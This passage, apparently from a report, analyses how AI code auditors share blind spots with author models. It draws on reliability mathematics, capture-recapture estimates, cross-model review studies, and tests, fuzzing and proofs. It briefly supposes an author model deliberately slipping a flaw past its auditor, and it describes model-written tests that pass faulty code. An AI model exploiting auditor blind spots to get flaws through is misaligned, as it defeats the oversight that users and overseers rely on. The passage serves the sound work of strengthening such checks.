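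Models also learn from much of the same text. If many published programs use the circle through three points where they should use the smallest circle enclosing them, every model that learns from those programs may make the same mistake. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes research in which an early version of Codex made mistakes similar to those of human programmers. The researchers attributed this to the large amount of human-written code in its training data, some of it faulty.

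The effect of shared training data is hard to separate from the effect of hard cases. Models learn from what people publish, including mistakes people made because the problem was hard. The students' experiment shows that programs can fail together even when their authors never learned from a common collection of code, but it can't show how much more often models fail together because they were trained on one.

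Developers sometimes train one model to imitate another's answers, a method called distillation. This could link models even more closely, because the new model may learn the other's mistakes along with its knowledge. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit that lists distillation, shared training text and similar methods of alignment training as sources of hidden dependence between model families. Distillation could explain the near-perfect match between text-unicorn and Palmyra if one learned from the other or both learned from a third model, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

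Nobody has yet changed one of these causes while keeping the others the same. Goel and colleagues point out that a proper test would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which researchers don't know how to do. Pairs from the same developer share training text, methods and often an architecture, so researchers can't tell which of these makes them more similar.

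The likely cause of a mistake affects which remedy is worth trying. If the specification is unclear, another model may make the same assumption, but asking the owner whether the 100 euros includes the discount resolves the ambiguity for every model. If a case is hard, the specification can describe it explicitly. The missile program's specification could have stated in one more sentence that the smallest circle around three points doesn't always pass through all of them. A model with different training is most likely to help when the mistake comes from training, but companies usually can't check how different two models' training was, because developers publish little about it.

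## How much protection is lost when author and auditor share mistakes?

A fault survives an audit if the author model makes it and every auditor misses it. The number of surviving faults therefore depends on how often the auditors miss the faults this particular author makes, which can be very different from their average miss rate.

Suppose a certain kind of program can contain 1,000 different faults. An auditor has a 5% chance of missing each of the 900 easy ones and an 80% chance of missing each of the 100 hard ones. One author model is equally prone to all of them and makes 100 faults, 90 easy and 10 hard. On average, the auditor misses 4.5 of the easy faults and 8 of the hard ones, or 12.5%. A second author model also makes 100 faults, but it shares some of the auditor's misunderstandings, so 80 are easy and 20 are hard. The auditor now misses an average of 4 easy faults and 16 hard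 ones, or 20%. If a company measures the auditor on the first model's code and then uses it on the second's, 60% more faults get through than the company expects.

In general, let $p_i$ be the chance that the author makes fault $i$, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the chances that auditors A and B miss it when it is there. The expected number of faults that survive both audits is

$$\sum_i p_i\,a_i\,b_i$$

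The formula assumes that, for any given fault, B is no more likely to miss it when A has missed it. This could be false if B reads A's report before starting. The formula also assumes that misses are accidental, and protection would be lower if the author model deliberately tried to get a flaw past the auditor.

An auditor can seem to get worse when the author model improves. Suppose a new version of the author makes only 10 easy faults instead of 80, but still makes the 20 hard ones. The author now makes 70% fewer faults, but the number the auditor misses falls only from 20 to 16.5, so the auditor's miss rate rises from 20% to 55%. OpenAI suggested a similar explanation for why its auditor found a smaller share of the faults in Codex's code than in code written by people.

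### What another auditor adds

Suppose a second auditor, with the same strengths and weaknesses as the first, also checks the code of the author that makes 80 easy faults and 20 hard ones. Each auditor misses 5% of the easy faults and 80% of the hard ones, or 20 of the 100 faults. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 20% of 20%, or 4 faults. But they both miss 80 × 0.05² = 0.2 of the easy faults and 20 × 0.8² = 12.8 of the hard ones, or 13 in total.

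| Number of auditors | Faults that all of them miss, if misses were unrelated | Faults that all of them miss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10.25 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 6.6 |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 2.1 |

Anyone who assumed unrelated misses would expect three auditors to leave fewer than one fault. In the example, it takes 14.

The extra auditors help so little because each audit removes mostly easy faults. The first auditor finds 76 of the 80 easy faults but only 4 of the 20 hard ones, leaving 4 easy and 16 hard. The next auditor misses 13 of these 20, or 65%, even though it would miss only 20% of the original 100.

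Even the estimate of 13 missed faults may be too low, because it is based on every hard fault having an 80% chance of escaping each audit. The auditor might instead always miss the same 16 hard faults and always find the other 4, which is also an 80% miss rate. A second copy would then miss the same 16, and the pair would miss 16.2 faults in total. A company can check which case applies by running the auditor many times on the same known faults and recording how often it misses each one.

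### Why independent auditors miss the same faults

The mathematics comes from N-version programming. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why we should expect separately written programs to fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee imagined a large population of programmers who each write a program for the same specification. Each input has a difficulty, which is the share of these programs that fail on it. If we pick two programs at random, the chance that both fail on a given input is its difficulty squared. The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of these squares.

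Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to repeated searches for faults in a single program. Faults take the place of inputs, and a fault's difficulty, $d$, is the chance that an audit misses it. The average is over the faults actually present, so it depends on the author. The chance that two audits of the same kind both miss a random fault is

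$$\text{mean}(d^2) = \text{mean}(d)^2 + \text{variance}(d)$$

The variance is the average squared distance of the difficulties from their mean. In the example, the mean is 0.2, so

$$\text{variance}(d) = 0.8 \times (0.05 - 0.2)^2 + 0.2 \times (0.8 - 0.2)^2 = 0.09$$

The chance of a double miss is therefore 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, or 13 faults in 100. The chance would be 0.04 if the misses were unrelated, and the variation in difficulty adds the other 0.09.

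Dividing by the mean gives the chance that an auditor misses a fault that another has already missed. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, give the equivalent formula for programs:

$$\text{mean}(d) + \frac{\text{variance}(d)}{\text{mean}(d)} = 0.2 + \frac{0.09}{0.2} = 0.65$$

Misses are unrelated overall only if the variance is zero, meaning every fault is equally hard to find. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If we choose the condition at random and toss both, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The coins don't affect each other, but both are more likely to land tails under the second condition.

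The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, an average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the variation in difficulty they assumed, reaching that rate takes 17 programs. They had no measurements of that variation and made it up, so the example doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

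In recent experiments, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how many shared failures to expect by chance, assuming that all tests are equally hard. When tests vary in difficulty, their measure can show more shared failures than expected even if the programs fail independently on every test.

### When auditors vote

So far, a fault has counted as found if any one auditor reported it. Some systems publish a finding only if several agents agree, to reduce false alarms. In the example, requiring a majority takes away most of the benefit of having more auditors. A majority vote among three auditors misses 18.5 of the 100 faults, compared with 20 for a single auditor, and a vote among five misses 18.9. With very many voters, the majority finds every easy fault and misses every hard one, so the number missed returns to 20.

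This happens because most auditors miss each hard fault, so adding voters makes it more likely that the majority will miss it. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern for N-version programs. In one of their examples, the vote was most reliable with seven programs and became less reliable as more were added.

### Choosing a different kind of check

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. For audits, this means that a fault can be hard for A to find but easy for B. The chance that both miss a random fault becomes

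$$\text{mean}(ab) = \text{mean}(a)\,\text{mean}(b) + \text{covariance}(a,b)$$

The covariance is positive if B tends to miss the faults that A misses, negative if B tends to find them, and zero if there is no tendency either way. When B is another run of A, the covariance equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's model, so it can't be negative. When B uses a different method, the covariance can be negative, and the pair then misses fewer faults on average than two unrelated auditors with the same miss rates.

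The table compares several second checks for the auditor in the example. "Easy" and "hard" mean easy and hard for that auditor.

| Second check | Easy faults it misses | Hard faults it misses | Faults it misses alone, of 100 | Faults the pair misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same auditor again | 5% | 80% | 20 | 13 |
| Equally good, unrelated misses | 20% | 20% | 20 | 4 |
| Weaker, unrelated misses | 40% | 40% | 40 | 8 |
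| Much weaker, unrelated misses | 70% | 70% | 70 | 14 |
| Equally good, opposite strengths | 25% | 0% | 20 | 1 |

A check that misses twice as many faults as the original auditor can still catch more of the faults that auditor missed than a second copy would. A second copy misses 65% of those faults, so any check that misses fewer is an improvement. The much weaker check misses 70% of them, which makes it slightly worse than a second copy even though its misses are unrelated to the original auditor's. Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 review likewise warns that, in N-version programs, a very different method can still be a bad choice if it is much less reliable.

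Without measurements, a company can rely on a more limited rule. A mixed pair, with one run of A and one of B, never misses more faults than the average of the numbers missed by two runs of A and by two runs of B, because the mean of $(a-b)^2$ can't be negative. So if two runs of A are as good as two runs of B, the mixed pair is at least as good as either, and better if the methods differ at all. The rule doesn't give the size of the improvement.

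### Two ways of checking railway software

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated their model with an experiment on simulated railway signalling programs. Students searched two programs for faults, some by reading the code and others by testing it. Each program contained eight planted faults, chosen from faults found at real contractors. The results cover 27 code readers and 36 testers. The researchers used the share of each group that missed a fault to estimate how hard it was to find by that group's method. They then used these estimates to calculate how many faults different pairs would miss.

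| Program | Two readers | Two testers | One of each | One of each, if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

A single tester did worse than a single reader, but a reader and a tester together did better than two readers. In the second program, the mixed pair also did better than it would have if the reader's and tester's misses had been unrelated. In that program, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers missed another.

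This is encouraging for mixed checks, but the experiment had only 16 faults, and the researchers had chosen ones that both methods could detect. It also compared two different methods, whereas two AI models that both read the code may be more like two people using the same method. When Nogueira and colleagues used voting among programs written by different models, the gain was less than half of what it would be if the programs failed independently, which suggests a positive covariance, at least for authors.

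The better method also depended on the type of fault. Readers missed 70% of the faults involving one feature of the track layout, while testers missed 29%. Readers missed 33% of the other faults, and testers missed 55%. Reading was better overall because only a quarter of the planted faults were of the first type. Testing would have been better if half had been of that type. A company that changes its author model may therefore need to test its auditors again, because the new model may make a different mix of faults.

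Averages for types of fault can also hide variation within each type. When Littlewood and colleagues treated all faults of a type as equally hard, they estimated that two readers would miss 20.7% of the faults across both programs. Calculating fault by fault raised the estimate to 24.4%.

Training both auditors on the same examples may barely reduce the number of faults that the pair misses. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a paper on N-version programs, examines a similar trade-off, in which testing makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. If training halves both auditors' miss rate on easy faults in the worked example, each misses 18 faults instead of 20, but the pair still misses almost 13.

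The number of surviving faults is also a poor measure of the harm they do. Suppose each easy fault in the example affects ten customers a year and each hard fault affects one. One audit then prevents 93% of the harm, although it finds 80% of the faults. If each hard fault instead affects ten customers and each easy fault affects one, the same audit prevents only 41% of the harm.

### Why the remaining faults stay hidden

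A company can't calculate these figures for its own code without knowing which faults both auditors missed. It might try to estimate how many there are with capture–recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then check what share of a later catch is marked. If half is, the first catch was probably about half the population. Researchers have used the method for software inspections since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

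For software, a fault that both auditors report is like a marked animal caught again. If the auditors find $n_1$ and $n_2$ faults, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

In the example, two similar auditors each find 80 faults and have 73 in common. The estimated total is 80 × 80 / 73, or about 87.7. Together they have found 80 + 80 − 73 = 87 faults, so less than one seems to remain, although 13 actually do.

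The estimate goes wrong because it assumes all faults are equally easy to find. The auditors agree on nearly all the easy faults, which makes it look as if they have found nearly everything. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) found that, in simulations of inspections by two people, a corrected version of the formula worked best for deciding whether to inspect again. The corrected formula allows for inspectors with different abilities but not for faults of different difficulty, and it also gives 87.7 here.

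*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested such methods on real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and none of the methods was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The researchers recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows for some faults being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it adds to the number of faults found half of those that only one of two auditors found, or three-quarters of those that only one of four found. In the example, it estimates that 7 faults remain after two audits, when the true number is 13, and about 6 after four audits, when the true number is 8.

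These estimates are better, but they still depend on someone finding a few of the hard faults. If the program contained ten more faults that no auditor could find, none of the counts would change.

The simple formula can also make a good pair of auditors look worse than a bad one. Together, the two auditors with opposite strengths find 99 of the 100 faults, but they have only 61 in common. The formula gives 80 × 80 / 61, or about 105 faults in total, so six seem to remain when only one does. A company that chose auditors by this estimate would choose the two similar ones, which leave 13.

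### What a second clean report is worth

Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 proposed changes each contain one fault, with the same mix of easy and hard faults as before. Assume for simplicity that the auditors never raise false alarms. The original auditor gives a clean report on all 900 sound changes and on 20 of the faulty ones. A change with a clean report therefore has a 2.2% chance of being faulty, compared with 10% before the audit.

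| Reports on the change | Sound changes that pass | Faulty changes that pass | Chance that a passing change is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| One clean report | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Another from a similar auditor | 900 | 13 | 1.4% |
| Another from an equally good auditor with unrelated misses | 900 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Another from an equally good auditor with opposite strengths | 900 | 1 | 0.1% |

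The strength of a clean report as evidence depends on how much more likely the report is for a sound change than for a faulty one. The first clean report is five times as likely for a sound change (100% compared with 20%). A second clean report from a similar auditor is only about 1.5 times as likely, because that auditor passes 65% of the faulty changes that reach it. If the second auditor instead has opposite strengths, its clean report is 20 times as likely.

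In each case, the engineer sees two clean reports and can't tell from them which row of the table applies. If the auditors are similar and the engineer treats their misses as unrelated, the real chance of a fault is more than three times what the engineer believes. Measuring each auditor's average miss rate wouldn't reveal the error, because all three second auditors miss 20% of the faults when tested alone. The company would have to test the second auditor on faults that the first one missed.

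Agreement that something is wrong can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose two auditors each raise a false alarm on 10 of 100 sound changes. If their false alarms were unrelated, they would share only one on average. But if 20 of the changes look suspicious, and each auditor flags those 40% of the time and the other 80 only 2.5% of the time, they will share about three.

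## Does an auditor from another developer do better?

In the worked example, two copies of one auditor together miss 13 of the 100 faults, while two equally good auditors whose misses were unrelated would miss 4. A company that adds an auditor from another developer hopes to bring the number of missed faults closer to 4.

An outside auditor can improve on self-review either because it is better at finding faults or because it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the code. If it is better at finding faults, a company could use it for every review, or have it write the code as well. If it makes different mistakes, the company should keep both models, because each will find faults that the other misses.

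To separate these reasons, an experiment has to compare a mixed pair of reviews, one by model A and one by model B, with two reviews by A and with two by B. If B is the better auditor, we would expect the mixed pair to beat two reviews by A for that reason alone. If the mixed pair also beats two reviews by B, A's review is adding something that a second review by B would not.

### Claude and GPT review each other's programs

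Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 medium and hard contest problems. One of the two models then reviewed each program. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run code. It had to return a final program, which could be the unchanged draft. Hidden tests checked whether the final program was correct.

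In the table, a fix is a failing draft that passes after the review, and a regression is a passing draft that fails after it.

| Author | Reviewer | Programs that pass | Fixes | Regressions | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 (71.6%) | | | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 106 (91.4%) | | | $0.23 |
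| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

Reviews by either model significantly improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but GPT-5.5's reviews made Opus's drafts significantly worse. Xiang and colleagues therefore recommend using Opus to review GPT-5.5, not the other way around. However, when they compared the two orders directly, the difference (104 passes against 96) was not significant.

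The number of passes depended mostly on which model did the reviewing. There were 104 or 106 passes after Opus reviewed the draft and 96 or 98 after GPT-5.5 did, whichever model had written it. We would expect this if capability matters most, but it also reflects the design, because a reviewer that returns a whole program can discard the draft and write its own solution. In one regression, Opus had correctly calculated medians with a sorted list, but GPT-5.5 rewrote the program around a heap and got it wrong.

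These results give no evidence that having a different model as the reviewer helped. When GPT-5.5 was the reviewer, Opus's drafts started 23 programs ahead of GPT-5.5's own drafts but finished two behind. Xiang and colleagues accept that their design cannot fully separate the effect of who reviews whom from the effect of the models' difference in ability.

GPT-5.5 also got most of the benefit of review by reviewing its own code, which added a net 15 programs, while Opus's review added 21. The paper's main significance tests leave out this comparison. The difference of six programs would be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test only if Opus's review succeeded on every problem where GPT-5.5's did. Some fixes also had little to do with finding faults. In one, Opus only removed formatting marks that had kept the test software from reading GPT-5.5's program.

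Cost also counts against having Opus review GPT-5.5's programs. Self-review cost about 95 cents for each additional correct program, while each of the six further correct programs from Opus's review cost about $2.50. Opus got 106 programs right when it wrote them itself with no review, at about half the cost of having it review GPT-5.5's programs.

### Pairing a Claude review with a GPT review

Song (2026) compared all three kinds of pair in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. He reused the 30 items by Claude Opus 4.6, with their 150 planted errors, from his study of new sessions. Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models reviewed them in 900 sessions, with three runs of each of ten kinds of review on each item.

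No outside model working alone was significantly better than Claude in a new session. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, at 32.3%, compared with 28.6% for Claude and 24.0% for the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The pairs differed more. One GPT-5.4 session failed, so the comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews covers 145 errors instead of 150.

| Pair of reviews | Of 150 errors | Of 145 errors |
|---|---|---|
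| Two by Claude | 64 (42.7%) | |
| One by Claude, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 (56.7%) | 82 (56.6%) |
| Two by GPT-5.4 | | 76 (52.4%) |

The mixed pair found significantly more errors than two Claude reviews. But the GPT-5.4 review in that pair found 64 errors alone, as many as the two Claude reviews found together. Most of the gain could come from GPT-5.4 being better at auditing this material. The mixed pair found only six more errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews, a difference that could be due to chance.

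Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors, but they tended to miss the same ones. Both missed 65 of the 150 errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been unrelated. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added as a third auditor, found only two of those 65.

The results for code are less favourable to outside auditors. Only ten of the 30 items were programs, and on those Claude had the higher F1, 40.7% against 37.2%. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors in code but made more reports that matched none of them. It did much better than Claude on documents, with 42.1% against 24.5%, so the overall figures may reflect performance on tutorials more than on programs. Song did not test these differences for significance.

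Outside auditors can also raise false alarms about things they haven't learned about. In Song's keyword-based count, 136 of their 1,995 false alarms claimed that Claude-specific features or tools did not exist. An auditor could make the same mistake about a software library that the author model has learned about but the auditor hasn't.

### How far to trust the 14-point gain

Song is the only author, and he took the Claude reviews from his earlier preprints, which have not been peer reviewed. He has no raw output for those reviews, and he excluded one run of Claude's self-reviews because most of its findings appear word for word in the script that created the files.

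The figures of 56.7% and 42.7% also come from the first run, in which Claude found 56 errors, compared with 37 and 29 in the other two. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%, so the published comparison uses the highest figure for each.

A program determined which errors a review had found by comparing line numbers and keywords. A matching line number was enough, so a review could get credit for an error it had not identified. The keywords came from Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. The language mismatch may have reduced Claude's matches and made GPT-5.4 look better by comparison.

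Finally, Claude planted the errors on instruction, so the test can't show whether an outside auditor catches the mistakes that the author model makes without noticing, which is the main reason to use one. Song also reanalysed published reviews of 900 answers, some of them faulty, by older models. A mixed pair caught 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than two reviews by the model that had written them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

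### One auditor and three authors

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that uses mistakes models made by themselves. Three models each attempted 113 tasks from open-source projects, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed all the code, including its own. It could read the change and the rest of the code base but not the task description. The researchers ran every review with two tools, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot, so most cells in the table contain two figures.

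| Author | Known problems | Share that GPT-5.6 Sol found | Problems it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 185 | 16.2%, 16.8% | 155, 154 |
| GPT-5.5 | 355 | 27.9%, 26.8% | 256, 260 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 342 | 26.9%, 23.7% | 250, 261 |

GPT-5.6 Sol found a clearly smaller share of the problems in its own code than in the other authors' code. A blind spot shared by author and auditor could explain this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also introduced about half as many problems as the other authors, and its problems may have been harder to find. The study didn't try another auditor on the same code, so it can't show which explanation is right.

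Whether the auditor and the author model came from the same developer made no visible difference. GPT-5.6 Sol found at least as large a share of the problems in code by GPT-5.5, also from OpenAI, as in code by Google's Gemini. It did worst at checking its own code, but that code still had the fewest problems left after the audit because GPT-5.6 Sol introduced so few. A company that switched to a weaker author model to get a more independent audit could easily end up with worse code.

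GPT-5.6 Sol also compiled the list of known problems, by comparing each program with a reference solution, and judged which of them each review had found. Any problem it missed in that comparison never entered the list, so the study may understate Sol's blind spots. Only 51 of the 882 listed problems explained why a program failed its task's tests, so most were minor in that sense.

Luo and colleagues mainly studied whether an auditor benefits from a record of how the author model worked, including its messages, commands and failed tests. With the full record, GPT-5.6 Sol found 2 to 7 percentage points more of the problems in the other models' code but about 1 point fewer in its own. When it first turned the record into a list of questions to check, it gained 8 to 12 points on the other models' code and 2 to 3 on its own. A model's record of its own work may repeat assumptions it already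 makes, although harder problems could again explain the smaller gain.

### Real pull requests and panels

When an AI product reviews AI-written code, it is usually the product that wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 public pull requests that one AI product wrote and at least one AI product reviewed. The product that wrote the pull request also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product did so in 45,269. Some pull requests had both kinds of review.

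Three of the four products Selvanayagam and Ghaleb compared made 58% to 65% more comments per pull request on code they had written themselves than on other code. This doesn't look like favouritism, but the two groups contained different kinds of changes, and most of the gap came from a small number of pull requests with many comments. The study also didn't measure whether the comments were right. Two products may run on the same model, and one product may run on several, so we can't tell from the records whether a different model reviewed the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb suggest planting known faults in realistic pull requests and comparing auditors that are the same as the system that wrote the code, related to it or independent of it.

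Like a pair, a panel of several models misses some faults. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, gave 150 code changes to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Minimax and Zhipu AI. All five found something in 55 of the changes, and none found anything in 19. The paper concludes that combining two models makes reviews worse, reporting a recall of 29.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 alone and 22.6% for Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.6 together. These figures can't be right, because pooling two sets of findings can't reduce the number of faults found.

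The paper's comparison of single models is more useful. Haiku, the smaller and cheaper of the two Claude models, found more faults than Sonnet. It also found more on a separate benchmark of 50 real pull requests, where its recall was 41.2% and Sonnet's was 22.1%. In the main test, the models used the instructions from an AI reviewer made by VibeOps, which employs one of the paper's authors.

The order can also be reversed. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), newer versions of Opus and Sonnet reported missing functionality nine and ten times, respectively, while Haiku did so once. At one setting, Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches, even though it had named the defect in 16 of them in its review. So a model's size and price don't show how well it audits.

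How a company uses a model can matter more than who developed it. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tested review tools on 1,000 real pull requests. With the best tool, models from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek had nearly equal F1 scores, from 18.2% to 19.4%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro alone ranged from 5.0% to 19.4%, depending on the tool. The three models may have found different faults despite their similar scores, but a company with a badly designed review process may still gain more by improving it than by adding another developer's model.

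### What companies and their customers say

GitHub argues that a model reviewing its own work is limited by its training and has the same blind spots it had when it did the work. Rubber Duck, a feature of GitHub's Copilot programming agent, instead uses a model from another developer as the reviewer. On a benchmark of difficult programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6.

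This shows that the combination can help, but GitHub doesn't report how Sonnet would have done with another copy of Sonnet as its reviewer. GPT-5.4 may also be a better reviewer than Sonnet. GitHub also has a commercial interest, because Copilot offers models from several developers, which gives customers who use two of them a reason to buy it. An update from GitHub (2026) added the reverse, with Claude reviewing the work of GPT models.

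Model developers also have a commercial interest in this question. Song notes that OpenAI offers a tool that lets Claude Code users call Codex to review code, which brings OpenAI business from Anthropic's customers.

paddo, who criticises Anthropic for relying on Claude alone, has published figures from his own logs. On 51 occasions, Codex, Grok or Gemini reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of these reviews, the outside model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One was a refund that the program counted twice after a payment service timed out. About a quarter of the outside models' findings were wrong.

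These reviews caught real bugs, but they don't show that the auditor had to come from another developer. paddo did not give the same changes to Claude for another review, and Anthropic's own auditor kept finding old faults through more than fifty rounds. Twelve of the 29 reviews that found serious bugs also came from one large pull request, and some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review.

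His trials of models writing code are better evidence that models differ. Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts at one change, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. Repeating the task with Opus would probably not have helped. On another change, every model failed.

### Choosing a pair

The evidence supports choosing an auditor for capability first, meaning measured skill at auditing the company's kind of code with the company's own tools. In both controlled experiments, most of the gain from a mixed pair came from the stronger reviewer. Neither experiment shows that a weaker model from another developer adds more than another review by the stronger model.

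When two auditors have similar skill, there is good reason to choose the one that differs more. Song's mixed pair found slightly more than two reviews by the stronger model, and the mathematics of mixed pairs favours different auditors when they are equally good. But coming from another developer is weak evidence that an auditor is different, so the company has to measure the difference.

Such a test should use faults that the author model made. According to paddo, Anthropic turns every past incident into a test case and keeps a change to its auditor only if the score improves. A company could use a similar collection to compare reviews by a mixed pair of models with two reviews by each model alone.

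Testing whether an auditor from another developer does better may require a large collection of known faults. Suppose the first auditor misses 40 of 200 known faults. A second run of the same auditor finds 8 of those 40, and a model from another developer finds 12. Even if the 12 include all 8, a difference of four faults could easily be chance. With 2,000 known faults and the same proportions, the other developer's model would find 120 and the second run 80, and that difference would be unlikely to be chance.

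The test should also include correct code, as in *SWR-Bench*, where half of the pull requests are clean. This matters most when the author model is good and the reviewer can rewrite its work. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Opus's 10 faulty programs and broke 13 of its 106 correct ones. At those rates, the review would improve the results only if more than about 29% of the drafts were faulty, but fewer than 9% were. An auditor that only reports suspected faults doesn't change the correct programs, but a person or another system then has to decide which reports to act on.

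## Which checks do not rest on a model's judgement, and what is left for people?

When run on an order of exactly 100 euros, the web shop's shipping function returns 5, however the author model and the auditor judge the code. Running the code can therefore expose faults that every AI auditor tends to miss. But it doesn't show that the fee should have been 0, so someone has to supply the correct fee. If the author model does, the same misunderstanding can make that figure wrong too.

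### One misreading in the code and its tests

Suppose the shop's owner asks for 10% off when a customer buys three or more of the same item. The author model takes this to mean three or more items in total, and writes both the function and its tests:

```python
def discount(basket):
    if sum(basket.values()) >= 3:
        return 0.10
    return 0

def test_discount():
    assert discount({"mug": 3}) == 0.10
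    assert discount({"mug": 2}) == 0
    assert discount({"mug": 2, "plate": 1}) == 0.10
```

All three assertions hold, so the test passes, but a customer with two mugs and a plate gets a discount that the owner never offered.

The last assertion tests the kind of basket that exposes the fault, but its expected result is wrong. The input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, so researchers say such a test triggers the fault but does not detect it. If a programmer later corrects the function, this test will fail, and the correction will look like a mistake.

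The usual measures of test quality don't help here. The tests run every line of the function, so their coverage is 100%. Mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to a program and checks whether any test fails, also gives a good result. A test fails if we change the 3 to a 2 or a 4. But a test also fails if we insert the correct condition, `any(n >= 3 for n in basket.values())`. Mutation testing only measures whether tests fail when the code changes, so it can't show whether the current code is right.

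Mutation testing can identify tests that check almost nothing. In the project described in *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring* (2026), nearly 40% of the unit tests that models wrote on their own added coverage but were ineffective, and the developers used mutation testing to find them.

### What the other checks decide

A program can run the old and new versions of some code on the same inputs and list the differences. Nobody has to write the expected results, because the old version supplies them. This works well when a change should leave behaviour alone, as in conversions from Python 2 to Python 3, though someone still has to decide whether 2 and 2.0 count as the same result. Faults carried over from the old version won't appear in the list. For a new feature, the comparison shows what changed but not whether the change was right. If a shop adds its first discount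 and the new code applies it to every basket of three or more items, the list would include all of those baskets, and the owner would have to notice the ones that don't qualify.

In fuzzing, a program chooses the inputs instead of the model. A fuzzer could try a million baskets, and a crash would reveal a fault even if nobody had specified the right discount. But the discount function doesn't crash on two mugs and a plate, so the fuzzer would find this fault only if someone added a rule such as "no discount unless the basket contains three of one item". If the model that wrote the function also wrote the rule, it would probably repeat its mistake and write "three items" instead.

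Static analysis applies fixed rules to code without running it, for example to find mismatched data types or known insecure patterns. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a system with 188 such rules. Further checks confirm, for instance, that every field in the specification appears in the code with the right name and type. No language model helps decide whether code passes, but these checks can't determine whether the code does what the specification's author intended. The discount function would pass because adding up the items is valid code.

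Formal proof can cover every possible input. Someone states a property of the program in a formal language, and a person or a model writes a proof that the program has it. A small program called a proof checker then tests each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects any invalid step, so users don't have to trust a model that writes the proof. The checker's small size matters because larger checking programs have faults too, as Anthropic showed by finding some in the Rust compiler and in Linux. Users still have to trust that the formal version of the program matches the one that runs.

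Let $b_i$ be the number of items of type $i$ in the basket. The author model could prove that, for every basket,

$$\text{discount}(b) = 0.10 \iff \sum_i b_i \ge 3$$

The checker would accept this proof because the statement is true of the function. But the owner wanted

$$\text{discount}(b) = 0.10 \iff \max_i b_i \ge 3$$

With the proof, a person only has to check a one-line statement instead of the whole program. This saves a lot of work if the program has thousands of lines and the statement is short, but for the discount function the statement is about as hard to check as the code.

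### How often model-written tests pass faulty code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write tests for faulty programs that models had produced. Tests written from the task description alone, in a new conversation, detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in a conversation that already contained the faulty code. The detection rate fell for all five models, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

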